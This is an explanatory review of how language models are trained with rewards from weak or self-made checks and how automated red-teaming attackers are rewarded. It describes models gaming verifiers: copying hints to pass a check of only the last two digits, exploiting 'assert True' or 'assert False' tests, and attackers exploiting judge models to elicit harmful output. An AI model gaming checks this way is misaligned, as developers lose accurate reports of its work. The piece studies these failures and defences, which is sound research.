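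Without the rule against contradictions, the search can end up giving every example the same label. If the model predicts the next "true" with 99% confidence after a long run of them, each label contributes −0.01 to the sum. Correct labels that the model predicts with 90% confidence score worse, contributing −0.11 each. Without the rule, this collapse almost always happened on Alpaca, a dataset of paired responses labeled by which is better, but it was rare on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Forbidding labels that prefer both A to B and B to A prevented the collapse on Alpaca.

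The table shows accuracy in percent after fine-tuning Llama models on labels from different sources.

| Task | Reference labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions (GSM8K) | 78.1 | 77.0 | 75.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 |
| Choosing the better response (Alpaca) | 65.5 | 68.0 | 65.2 |
| Guessing an author's gender | 80.5 | 79.7 | 77.0 |

The reference labels are correct answers except on Alpaca, where each comes from one human annotator. CCS scored only 67.0% on GSM8K and 63.0% on TruthfulQA. On the gender task, people were correct about 60% of the time, so human labels would have hidden an ability the model already had.

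Wen and colleagues also used ICM to build a reward for reinforcement learning. They used the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on those labels, and used it to train an assistant. On average, this assistant matched one trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. The scores came from a reward model for Claude 4 Opus, so the comparison measures agreement with Anthropic's existing standard rather than with an exact check.

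### What selects the right concept

Logical consistency does little to determine which labels ICM chooses. Reversing every label in a set of paired comparisons creates no contradictions, so ICM can reject the reversed set only if its labels are less predictable to the model. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) develop this into a theory in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. They define coherence as the log-probability the model gives a whole set of answers, predicting each from the earlier ones. They prove that, among a broad family of similar methods, favouring coherent answers gives the best guaranteed accuracy when the model making the predictions is close to the process that generated the true answers. In their view, pretraining supplies the supervision. The theorem also assumes some correct labels, and extending it to the case with none is still partly a conjecture.

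This explains why ICM failed a test that Wen and colleagues constructed. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentions the sun, but told the model only to judge which was better. ICM did no better than chance, because nothing in pretraining connects poetic quality with the sun. More generally, they say, ICM can find only concepts that are already salient to the model.

In practice, the bigger danger is that a method may learn a concept that stands out more than the intended one. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets with this problem and found no method that handled them reliably. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, most methods sorted them by political leaning. Accuracy also fell when nearly all the training examples had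 the same true label, as they would in a search for rare malicious code. A third problem was questions without a clear answer, on which a good method should be unsure. Combining several predictors, or adding labelled examples from an easier task, helped only partly.

For prompting, Canavan and colleagues tested a method related to ICM that needs less compute and repeatedly relabels the data using its own previous labels. An earlier comparison found that the two methods produce labels of similar accuracy, so ICM probably has the same weaknesses, but this is an inference.

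*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) applies ICM to predicting the survey answers of different groups. On GlobalOpinionQA, accuracy was 71.7% with ICM labels in the prompt and 71.2% with the true survey answers. Equally accurate but less coherent labels did worse, as Wen and colleagues had also found. Results varied by country, with large gains for Turkey and Jordan, none for Nigeria or Russia, and a loss for Brazil. The model may have learned less accurate information about opinion in some countries, which coherence can't correct.

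The advantage of coherent labels seems to conflict with the finding by Wilson and colleagues that patterned errors do more damage than random ones. The results probably differ because the patterns differ. Labels that follow the model's own concept of correctness make that concept easy to learn, even if some are wrong, while a rule that rewards short wrong answers teaches a different concept.

### Voting on a rephrased question

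Co-rewarding uses consistency between a question and its rephrasing as a reward in reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues use a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to rephrase each training question. The policy answers both versions, and the majority answer to each version becomes the label for responses to the other.

If both versions have the same majority answer, the labels are exactly those of an ordinary majority vote. The method differs only when the majorities disagree. Suppose the original question gets a wrong answer 40% of the time and the correct one 30%, while the rephrased question has these shares reversed. Ordinary voting would make the policy steadily surer of the wrong answer to the original. Under Co-rewarding, the original takes the correct answer as its label and the rephrased version takes the wrong one. With a drift penalty of β = 1 and the two versions treated separately,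 one round of full optimization gives:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original question, before | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Original question, after | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Rephrased question, before | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Rephrased question, after | 0.26 | 0.54 |

The two versions have now swapped majority answers, so the next round pushes each back toward its previous one. Neither answer becomes dominant while the two versions disagree. In a real network, the two versions share weights, so the opposing pushes would partly cancel. Co-rewarding therefore slows commitment to an answer that depends on wording, but, just like voting, it reinforces a misconception that appears in both versions.

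Rewarding consistency also doesn't rule out a policy that gives the same answer to every question. Zhang and colleagues show a policy trained by majority vote that correctly works out 142 and then gives "0" as its final answer. A policy that answered "0" to every question would also be consistent across every rephrasing.

The training results fit this analysis. On MATH, a set of 7,500 problems, training with Co-rewarding remained stable, while training with majority vote collapsed. On DAPO-14k, which has about 14,000 problems, both collapsed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the results differ because MATH questions can be rephrased in more varied ways.

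A second version of Co-rewarding stayed stable on both datasets, but it doesn't use rephrasing. Its labels come from voting among a teacher model's answers, and the teacher's weights are a slowly updated average of the policy's past weights. A third version combines the teacher with rephrasing. The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen3-4B-Base after training on DAPO-14k.

| Source of the labels | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC |
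|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 73.4 | 64.1 | 40.8 |
| Vote on the rephrased question | 73.8 | 75.9 | 43.8 |
| Vote by the slow teacher | 77.8 | 91.9 | 48.5 |
| Slow teacher and rephrasing | 79.2 | 90.5 | 49.0 |
| Correct answers | 83.6 | 85.1 | 52.9 |

Slowing down the verifier mattered much more here than checking consistency. Some of the apparent benefit of rephrasing also comes from having twice as many questions. When Qwen3-8B-Base was trained on MATH with ordinary voting on the original questions, it scored 89.8% on GSM8K. Voting on both the original and rephrased questions, without exchanging labels between them, raised the score to 93.5%, and exchanging labels raised it only to 93.7%. The exchange contributed more on MATH-500, where it accounted for 1.0 of the 1.4 points gained.

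### Edits whose effects a solver computes

In *NormWorlds-CF*, Zhang (2026) rewards a model for describing how an edit changes the outcome of a small system of rules. In one example, apprentices may not enter an archive, anyone on an emergency rescue may, and the rescue rule takes priority. Alice is an apprentice on an emergency rescue, so she may enter. Removing the emergency means she may not enter, removing the priority rule leaves the conflict unresolved, and adding an irrelevant fact changes nothing.

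The model sees the original and edited versions. It has to identify which of four kinds of edit occurred and list what changed, including the answer, the supporting facts and the status of each argument. A solver program computes the correct list, so the signal is a gold reward. The experiment therefore tests whether relations are worth rewarding, not whether a model can supply them itself.

Zhang compared three rewards. The first checked mainly whether the model got the change in the answer right, the second required the whole record to be exact, and the third gave partial credit for each part of the relation. The table shows the share of 240 test pairs that Qwen3-4B got right, averaged over three runs.

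| Measure | Answer only | Exact record | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the answer | 0.743 | 0.610 | 0.747 |
| Kind of edit | 0.540 | 0.608 | 0.594 |
| Whether the edit matters at all | 0.703 | 0.790 | 0.781 |
| Every listed change | 0.435 | 0.431 | 0.443 |

Rewarding relations didn't noticeably improve the model's answers, but it did improve its explanations of why they changed. The answer-only reward encouraged the shortcut of reporting a meaningful change too often, which helped with edits that mattered and hurt with those that didn't. The model recognized the kind of edit slightly better with the exact-record reward than with partial credit, but in 44% of the exact-record groups every response earned the same reward, so the model had nothing to learn from them. Partial credit reduced that share to 11%.

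The results for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B are weaker evidence. Partial credit raised its score for recognizing whether an edit mattered from 0.267 with the answer-only reward to 0.375. But half the test edits mattered, so giving the same valid response every time would have scored 0.50. On kinds of rule systems absent from training, its accuracy at naming the edit was 0.258 with partial credit. That was no better than with the exact-record reward, and about what it would have scored by naming the same kind of edit every time.

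### Relations for training and relations for auditing

The most useful relations for a reward are those that rule out errors the policy is likely to learn. A policy can easily learn to answer "0" to every question, which is consistent across all rephrasings, so a mathematics reward should include edits that change the answer by a known nonzero amount. Finding that amount when the edit changes a number in a word problem may require solving the problem, unless the edit is as simple as adding one item to a total.

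A relation can be used to improve a policy or to measure it, but it works poorly for both at once. Suppose a policy is right 20% of the time, and all of its correct responses pass a relation, along with 30% of its wrong ones. As with any fixed verifier, full optimization raises the pass rate to 100% but accuracy only to 0.20/(0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30), or about 45%. Every response then passes, so passing no longer helps distinguish right responses from wrong ones.

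Suppose the trainer held out a second relation with the same error rates as the first, and that the two relations err independently. The trained policy would pass the second relation on about 62% of its responses (0.45 + 0.55 × 0.30). The gap between this and its 100% pass rate on the first relation reveals the problem without requiring known correct answers. Adding the second relation to the reward would have raised accuracy to about 74%, but both pass rates would then be 100% and would not reveal the remaining errors.

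The independence assumption is doubtful because a wrong answer that stays the same under one rephrasing will usually stay the same under another. A second set of paraphrases would therefore be a poor audit of a policy trained on the first. An edit that changes the correct answer is a better choice. The audit also must not be used to make training decisions, because choosing the checkpoint with the best audit score rewards the policy for passing the audit. Even a well-chosen relation can miss a misconception that the policy applies consistently. In the basket example, the method that ignores quantities passes all three relations, and detecting the error requires an edit to a quantity or one known total for a basket with several of the same item.

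## Code rewarded by tests the model wrote

Running a program is one of the few checks that don't depend on a model's judgment. If a test requires f(2) to equal 4, a Python interpreter can determine whether it does, and training can't change how the interpreter runs the code. When a model writes the test, the execution is still external and exact, but the requirement that f(2) equal 4 comes from inside the system.

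Even tests written by people can miss the intended task. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes training tasks built from bug fixes that developers have merged, with a test script supplying the reward. Tests that have been confirmed to run and to separate good code from bad may still not match the instruction the model receives.

### A misread median

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list. When the list has an even number of values, the median is the average of the two middle ones, so the median of 1, 3, 5 and 9 is 4. A model that mistakenly uses the upper of the two writes a program that returns 5. It then writes two tests, one requiring 2 for the list 3, 1, 2 and another, based on the same mistaken rule, requiring 5 for the list 1, 3, 5, 9. The interpreter runs both tests correctly, the program passes, and the model receives full reward for incorrect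 code.

A correct program fails the second test. If 6 of 8 sampled programs take the upper value and 2 take the average, GRPO gives the wrong programs an advantage of +0.58 and the correct ones −1.73. Training therefore pushes the model away from the right answer. Adding more tests based on the same misreading would have the same effect.

A metamorphic relation can expose this error. Changing the sign of every number should change the sign of the median, but the wrong program returns 5 for the original list and −3 for the negated one, because negation reverses the order of the two middle values. Shuffling the list or adding 10 to every number does not expose the error.

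### Absolute Zero: the program defines the answer

One way to avoid the problem is to ask only what a given program does. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, train a single model to write such tasks and solve them:

1. The model writes a short program and an input.
2. Python runs the program, and the output completes the task. The system discards programs that crash, use restricted packages or give different outputs on two runs.
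3. The same model attempts the task. It may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program from examples and a short description.
4. Python checks the answer, and training updates the model as both task writer and solver.

The solver's main reward is 1 for a correct answer. The task writer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate, or nothing if the solver always or never succeeds. A task solved in one of eight attempts earns 0.875, and a task solved in seven of eight earns 0.125. Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest reward to tasks that the solver almost never gets right.

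When the task is to predict a program's output or find an input that produces a given output, running the program in Python effectively gives a ground-truth reward. A program named "median" that returns 5 is still a valid task if the question is only what it returns. The check for randomness is slightly unreliable, because a program that returns one output 90% of the time and another 10% of the time has an 82% chance of returning the same output on two runs.

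Writing a program from a description is different, because the model also writes the description and nothing checks it. If the description asks for the median but the original program takes the upper value, a solver that follows the description will fail. The interpreter also can't check whether any of these tasks teaches anything useful.

Training raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder from 40.2 to 50.4. The best earlier model, which had trained on 57,000 curated mathematics examples, scored 48.6. The coder model's average rose by 5.0 points on code and 15.2 on mathematics, even though it trained only on code tasks. Some of the mathematics gain could come from answering in a better format, since even random rewards helped a related Qwen model. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points overall.

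### R-Zero: no interpreter at all

Most questions don't come with a program that defines the answer. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) generates mathematics questions without any outside check. It trains two copies of a model in turn, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them.

The Solver answers each question ten times, and its most frequent answer becomes the label. If that answer has a share p of the ten, the Challenger's reward is

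1 − 2 · |p − ½|

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch. The reward is highest when half the answers agree. The updated Challenger then writes 8,000 questions, and the system keeps those on which 3 to 7 of the ten answers agree. Finally, the Solver trains on these questions and earns 1 for each response that matches the label.

The label is a majority vote, so He et al. classify R-Zero, like TTRL, as an intrinsic method. Nothing checks that the answer is correct or even that the question makes sense. A question with two equally natural readings could split the Solver's answers evenly, earn the Challenger full reward and pass the filter.

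R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6 to between 49 and 50 (the reported figures differ slightly). It also beat Absolute Zero on this average for all four models compared, although Absolute Zero trains on much more reliable answers. The most likely reason is that R-Zero practises mathematics directly. Training with a noisy check on the target task can improve results more than training with an exact check on a less relevant one.

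The gains ended after the third round, when the 4-billion-parameter model's average fell from 49.1 to 46.5. The labels had become less accurate as the questions got harder. Measured against GPT-4o's answers, their accuracy fell from 79% to 63% over the first three rounds. On another sample, measured against Gemini's answers, it fell from 71% to 49%. The gap between these estimates shows how hard it is to audit such a system without an answer key.

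Label accuracy alone doesn't explain the decline. A 0.6-billion-parameter model started to get worse when about 71% of its labels were right, while the larger model kept improving until fewer than half of its labels were. When both roles shared one set of weights, the labels were less accurate from the start and the model's scores peaked after the first round. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote.

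### Training the coder and the tester together

*ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) returns to executable code but lets the model write the tests. The programming problems come from an existing dataset, without solutions or tests. For each problem, one model writes eight programs and eight tests, and the interpreter runs every program on every test. A selection rule then uses only the 64 results to pick a group of programs that seem likely to be correct. Programs in that group receive a reward of 1, and the others receive 0.

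The median shows how the selection can go wrong. Suppose the rule picks the programs that pass the most tests.

| Tests | Program that takes the average | Program that takes the upper value |
|---|---|---|
| Four with odd-length lists | pass 4 | pass 4 |
| Three requiring the upper value | pass 0 | pass 3 |
| One requiring the average | pass 1 | pass 0 |
| Total passed | 5 | 7 |

The wrong program earns the highest reward, even though most of the tests are valid. The interpreter verifies all 64 results, but nothing checks whether the tests themselves are correct, and three of them are not.

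Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, derive when this kind of vote works. Let u be the probability that a test is correct, a the probability that a wrong program passes a correct test, and b the probability that it passes an incorrect one. They assume that correct programs pass every correct test and fail every incorrect one. A correct program then passes a fraction u of the tests on average, and a wrong one passes u·a + (1 − u)·b. The difference is

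μ = u · (1 − a) − (1 − u) · b

If μ is positive, adding tests makes the correct program more likely to win. In the median example, u is 5/8, a is 4/5 and b is 1, so μ is −0.25 and adding similar tests makes the wrong program more likely to win. Bad tests do little harm when wrong programs also fail them, but they become dangerous when programs and tests share a mistake, which is more likely when one model writes both.

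The test writer also needs a reward. If it earned points only for tests that the selected programs pass, it could write "assert True", which every program passes. ZeroCoder therefore adds a second term. A tool makes small changes to a selected program, producing variants called mutants, and the test earns more the more mutants it fails:

test reward = agreement + λ · (share of mutants that fail)

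Agreement is 1 if the selected program passes the test and 0 otherwise, and λ rises from 1 to 1.5 during training. A test that can't run loses a point.

This formula solves the problem with "assert True", which now earns 1, while a test that also catches 60% of the mutants earns at least 1.6. But "assert False" fails every mutant, so it earns λ, which is at least as much as "assert True" earns and up to 1.5 later on. The second term also assumes that the selected program is right. If that program takes the upper value and a mutant computes the true median, a test earns credit for rejecting the correct mutant.

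With its best selection rule, ZeroCoder raised the average code score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct from 34.7 to 39.8. The other three rules gave scores between 35.1 and 36.3, and choosing among the rules without labels would be difficult. In the best run, the share of mutants that the tests caught on LiveCodeBench rose from 6.2% to 20.1%, but the share of tests that a correct solution passes fell from 84.4% to 75.2%. Either some use of the "assert False" loophole or harder tests, which are easier to get wrong, would produce this pattern.

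When Fan and colleagues trained the coder but not the test writer, the score fell below its starting value, to 31.1 with a fixed set of tests and 32.9 with new tests at each step. Even when they trained both, the selection rules could become less accurate over time, which they call selector drift. Using ten problems with known solutions to adjust the rule before each step and to supply some gold rewards raised the final score to 42.2.

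Wang and colleagues also train a coder and a tester together, but they reward the coder using existing correct tests. Their method needs no reference programs, and it raised code accuracy by 5.3 points on average. They then used one of their trained testers to write all the tests for training another model, which improved about as much as it did with labelled tests. This result is encouraging, but the tester's own training relied on correct tests, so it doesn't show that a model can learn this way without any.

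### The same failure in program repair

Weak tests caused problems well before language models could write useful code. Automatic repair systems such as GenProg take a buggy program and a set of tests, then search possible edits until the program passes. In 2012, GenProg's developers reported fixing 55 of 105 bugs for $8 each.

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches from GenProg and two similar systems. Errors in the evaluation software had allowed most of the patches to be accepted even though they didn't produce correct outputs on the tests. For GenProg, only 18 of the 55 bugs had a patch that produced correct outputs on the tests, and only 2 had a correct patch.

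Many of the patches that passed the tests removed functionality, which can eliminate a bug along with the feature that contained it. To show how weak the tests were, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that could only remove functionality. Kali produced at least as many correct patches, and at least as many that passed the tests, as each of the earlier systems.

In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) call this problem overfitting. They repaired programs using one set of tests and evaluated the repairs with another. The repairs were unlikely to increase the share of independent tests passed, and in programs that already passed most tests, they were as likely to break something as to fix it. Better test coverage produced better patches. Novice programmers also overfitted to the tests, so the problem isn't specific to automated search.

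### Training on a leaky test suite

Reinforcement learning also searches for programs that pass the tests, but it changes a model that later has to solve other problems. Weak tests that accept bad programs may or may not damage that model. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested this directly after registering the main predictions.

The experiment used MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each, and MBPP+, which adds about 105 tests per problem. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 problems, rewarding it with the original tests in one group of runs and only the added tests in the other. Each group had five runs of 400 steps. Zhang used the added tests to score both groups on problems kept out of training.

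The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training, but on new problems the models trained with the additional tests were only 0.20 points better. The upper confidence bound on that difference was 0.75 points, well below the 1.5 points Zhang set in advance as the largest acceptable loss. The share of rewarded programs that failed the additional tests stayed at around 15% throughout training.

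A correct program can fail an additional test, because those tests have errors too. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed them and confirmed that 48% were wrong. Most of the others failed for reasons such as a faulty test, an invalid input or a time limit. For two other models, the confirmed shares were 45% and 63%.

Samples from the untrained model predicted where these programs would appear in training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem and measured how many of those that passed the original tests failed the additional ones. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of such programs among those rewarded in training. The untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs, so training seems to have rewarded existing mistakes rather than taught the model to exploit the tests.

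The small loss isn't strong evidence that weak tests are harmless. Both groups improved by less than 3 points on new MBPP problems, which left little room for a difference between them. The mistakes were also varied, which makes them much harder for training to amplify than one wrong answer accepted on many questions. On the problem with the most confirmed errors, all 55 wrong programs were different.

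### A verifier that checks only the last two digits

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) studied a task where a model had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint earned full reward on every prompt.

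The researchers first fine-tuned a 0.5-billion-parameter model on examples that were 30% correct, 30% wrong but accepted, and 40% rejected. They then trained it with GRPO for 20 rounds. On test prompts, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the final answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

Their theory explains when accepted errors take over. Let G be the correct responses, H the wrong ones that pass, and N the rejected ones, and assume that the verifier never rejects a correct response. For each group, let s be the direction in which changing the model's parameters raises the group's log-probability fastest, with a length equal to the rate of increase. The share q of accepted responses that are wrong grows when

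(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q · ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term is positive if learning to prefer correct responses over rejected ones also pushes the model towards accepted errors. The second term is never negative, and it grows with q because more of the reward goes to errors when they are more common. If the first term is −0.3 and the squared length is 1, accepted errors become less likely when they make up less than 30% of accepted responses and more likely when they make up over 30%. This threshold shifts during training because both values change.

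Small simulations showed the same dependence on the starting point. When 10% of accepted responses were wrong at the start, reward and accuracy both rose. At 30%, accuracy rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

The records of a training run can't show which case applies. Suppose two worlds have the same verifier but differ in which accepted answers are correct. Every response, reward and update has the same probability in both worlds, so an alarm based only on those records goes off equally often whether or not accepted errors exist. Moya and colleagues prove that, for the same reason, no correction based on these records alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. Detecting the problem requires outside information about correctness, for example from a person who knows the right answer.

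### Auditing some of the accepted answers

Their remedy is to audit some accepted answers and lower the probability of those that turn out to be wrong. Doing this directly can also suppress correct answers, because the same parameters produce both. They therefore remove the part of the correction that would slow the rise in the acceptance rate. As long as the verifier accepts every correct answer, the acceptance rate is the probability of a correct answer plus the probability of an accepted error, so any probability the correction takes from accepted errors goes to correct answers.

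With audits of every accepted answer, final accuracy was 97.2%. Auditing a random quarter of them still gave 95.2%, compared with 2.2% without audits.

The theorem behind the method assumes that audits cover all the accepted errors the model can produce, so it doesn't guarantee the result obtained when they covered a quarter. Covering a quarter probably worked because the prompts encouraged one kind of error, copying hints, and penalizing some copied hints discourages copying in general. Varied errors like those in Zhang's experiment would probably require more audits. Because the audits become part of the training signal, measuring the result fairly requires a separate sample.

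### What the proof checker Lean certifies

Audits and additional tests can cover only some of a program's possible inputs, while a proof can cover all of them. In Lean, a programming language and proof checker, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a formal statement's proof. Barring a bug in the kernel, an accepted proof establishes that the statement follows from Lean's axioms and any others the proof adds. A training system that rewards Lean proofs must therefore reject those that add unapproved axioms or use "sorry", a placeholder for a missing step.

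Checking a proof is about as close to a perfect verifier as training can get when people fix the statement in advance and a model supplies only the proof. But if the model also writes the statement, it can misread "median" again. Suppose the statement requires the program to return the value at position n/2 of every nonempty sorted list of length n. Lean counts positions from 0 and rounds whole-number division down, so for the list 1, 3, 5, 9 the program must return 5, the value at position 2. A valid proof would then establish that the program returns the upper middle value of every even-length list.

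Other mistakes make a statement too easy to prove. A statement that applies only to lists whose length is both even and odd can be proved whatever it concludes, because no such list exists. Lean's conventions can also differ from what a reader expects. For example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 when both are natural numbers. Rewarding a model for proving its own statements would encourage such cases, just as rewarding a test writer only for agreement encourages tests like "assert True".

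Lean can help check a statement, but someone who knows what a median is must supply examples, such as the fact that the median of 1, 3, 5, 9 is 4. Lean would then reject every attempt to prove that the incorrect formal definition gives 4 for that list, which would expose the mistake.

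## Attackers rewarded by the model they attack

Safety tests usually contain hundreds or thousands of questions, while deployed language models process billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that a failure too rare to appear in the tests can therefore occur after deployment. To find such failures, testers train one model, the attacker, to write prompts that make another model, the target, misbehave. Developers can then fix the weaknesses before release.

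The attacker's reward depends on how the target responds to each prompt. *Toward a public science of model behavior* notes that tests of behaviour, unlike mathematics problems, generally don't come with a correct answer. Testers instead write a rubric that defines the behaviour, and a judge model applies it.

An attack succeeds only if the target is likely to give a certain response and that response is harmful or shows the behaviour sought. The target's own probabilities show how likely it is to give the response, which is what the tester wants to measure, but not whether the response is harmful.

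### Investigator agents

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, call their attackers investigators. In the simplest version, the tester chooses an exact output y, the investigator writes a prompt x, and the reward is

log p(y|x)

where p(y|x) is the probability that the target writes y in response to x. This reward needs no judge, and it can rank prompts that almost always fail. Suppose one prompt gives the output a probability of one in a million and a better prompt gives it one in ten thousand. A hundred sampled responses to each would probably include no successes, but the better prompt still earns 4.6 more.

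Two further terms reward varied and fluent prompts. If both have a weight of 1, the optimal-policy formula describes the ideal investigator, with log p(y|x) as the reward, the target's own distribution over prompts as the reference, and β = 1:

π*(x|y) ∝ p(x) · exp(log p(y|x)) = p(x) · p(y|x)

By Bayes' rule, this is the probability under the target that the text before y was x. The ideal investigator would therefore favour prompts that are both plausible and effective, though the experiments used other weights.

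Even when the reward is the exact probability that the target writes an output, it can be weak evidence that the target tends to write that output unprompted. The target may write it only because the prompt already contains it, and in some training runs the attacker learned mainly to exploit this copying.

For harmful requests, the chosen output was only an opening sentence that agreed to help. A response can begin that way and then contain nothing harmful, so Li and colleagues added a judge to the reward to limit reward hacking. In one example from the judge's instructions, a response that agrees to explain how to make a bomb but then describes baking a cake gets a harmfulness score of 2 out of 10. With the best of 25 prompts for each request, the investigator succeeded on all 50 test requests, as graded by GPT-4. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this grader wrongly accepts some responses.

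Another version rewarded the investigator according to how likely a judge was to give the desired answer to a question about the response. The judge and the target were the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. To elicit false statements, the researchers took known wrong answers from TruthfulQA and asked the judge whether the response supported them. This task didn't require knowledge of what was true, so any misconceptions the judge shared with the target should have mattered less.

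A response can satisfy the rubric without being a real failure. In one published example, the target describes how a vampire's bite changes a person's body, which supports a false claim but may just be storytelling. A response may also show a personality trait only because the prompt asked for it. In a related method, Anthropic addresses this with a filter model that measures how explicitly a prompt asks for bad behaviour. Li and colleagues report some reward hacking against model judges and suggest giving judges tools or external databases.

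### The propensity bound

Rare behaviours are harder to find when there is no exact target output. If the target model shows a behaviour in one response out of 10,000, nearly every group of samples receives only zero rewards, and GRPO learns nothing. In 2025, Neil Chowdhury and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, introduced the propensity bound to address this problem. Transluce's summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page describes it as a lower bound on how often and how much a model's responses satisfy criteria written in ordinary language.

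*Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples responses from a separate proposal model, which shows the behaviour more readily than the original target. The method then adjusts the reward for how likely the original target would have been to produce each response.

A bound of this kind takes one line to derive. For a given prompt, let p(y) and q(y) be the probabilities that the target and the proposal model write response y, and let S(y) be the judge's score, above 0 and at most 1. Then

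log E_p[S] = log E_q[S · p/q] ≥ E_q[log S + log p − log q]

where E_p and E_q are averages over responses from the target and the proposal model. The equality holds because the factor p/q corrects for sampling from a different model. The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. The right-hand side can serve as the reward.

Suppose the target shows the behaviour in one of 10,000 responses to prompt A and one of 1,000 responses to prompt B. With 64 samples from the target, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is 0.6% for A and 6% for B. Suppose also that the proposal model writes only responses that show the behaviour, in the same proportions as the target would. Each response to A is then 10,000 times as likely from the proposal model as from the target, so the reward for A is log(1/10,000), or −9.2. The reward for B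 is −6.9, so a single sample is enough to rank the two prompts. With a less suitable proposal model, the bound still holds but is lower.

The bound is only as good as the judge, whose score appears on both sides of the inequality. If the judge makes false accepts, the result is a lower bound on how often the target satisfies the judge, and the target may show the behaviour far less often. The correction for probability could even favour false accepts. Suppose the target has a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering one prompt with a harmful response, and a 1 in 100 chance of answering another with a harmless response that the judge wrongly accepts. With ideal proposal models for each, the harmless response earns the higher reward, −4.6 compared with −9.2.

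In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann, a co-author of the method, mentions two other limits. People find it hard to agree on what counts as a behaviour such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The method also finds situations in which a behaviour occurs but doesn't show how common those situations are in real use.

How well testers search can also change which models look safest. *BLOOM-WILT*, an auditing method, finds rare misbehaviour in target outputs that are at least as probable as those a baseline method finds. It did better than the baseline in 30 of 32 settings and overturned earlier safety rankings.

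### The target as judge

In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA compared a standard Qwen3-8B with the model under attack as the judge that supplies the attacker's reward. They trained the attacker, also a Qwen3-8B, to pursue 15 goals, such as eliciting insults or threats. For each goal, the much larger Qwen3-235B wrote five yes-or-no questions, which the judge used to decide whether an attack had succeeded.

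Padmakumar and colleagues report that using the target as the judge was generally more effective, but they give no separate figures. Their best attacker trained against Gemma-3-12B, which also judged its own responses.

This doesn't show that a model has special insight into its own outputs. The targets Gemma-3-12B and Mixtral-8x22B are larger than Qwen3-8B and may simply be better judges. Qwen3-8B was also the attacker's starting model, so as a judge it may have shared some of the attacker's errors. Comparing the target with an unrelated judge of the same size would help separate these explanations.

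A target may also be a poor judge of the failures that testers most want to find. If it doesn't recognize a request as harmful, it will probably comply, and it may then judge its own response harmless. The attacker would receive no reward for finding that weakness. Padmakumar and colleagues didn't test for this.

Qwen3-235B scored success on the training goals by applying the rubric questions to responses to new prompts. The best attacker succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 33.89% for the untrained Qwen3-8B. Since training had rewarded the attacker for satisfying the same questions, some of this gain could come from exploiting flaws in them.

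For six goals left out of training, Padmakumar and colleagues used detectors from garak, an open-source tool that checks responses with pattern matching and other programmed rules. The success rate rose from 20.87% before training to 29.35% after. The smaller gain can't be used to estimate how many of the earlier successes were false accepts, because the goals were different and probably harder to transfer to.

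Programmed detectors make mistakes too. The malware detector only checks whether a response contains code, so when an earlier experiment used it as the reward, the attacker learned to elicit code of any kind. The detector also missed some code, including code in languages its patterns didn't cover. Padmakumar and colleagues found no significant reward hacking with the rubric judges, but no humans labelled the responses, so the true success rates are unknown.

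### What human labels show

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger et al., 2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. The responses came from four target models under five attack methods. Human labellers agreed with the judge on only 1,437 of them, or 22% (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses). The labelling standard was also lenient, because labellers rated whether the target complied, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful.

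Standard evaluations count an attack on a request as successful if the judge flags any of the responses. Schwinn and colleagues correct this success rate using the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful:

corrected success rate = reported success rate × precision

In the paper's main example, best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, had the highest reported success rate but the lowest corrected one. This can happen when a method's precision is low. A hypothetical method with a reported rate of 90% and a precision of 0.2 would have a corrected rate of 18%, while one with a reported rate of 60% and a precision of 0.5 would have a corrected rate of 30%.

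Human ratings of harmfulness also stayed largely flat as the attacks progressed. More optimization therefore didn't consistently produce more harmful responses.

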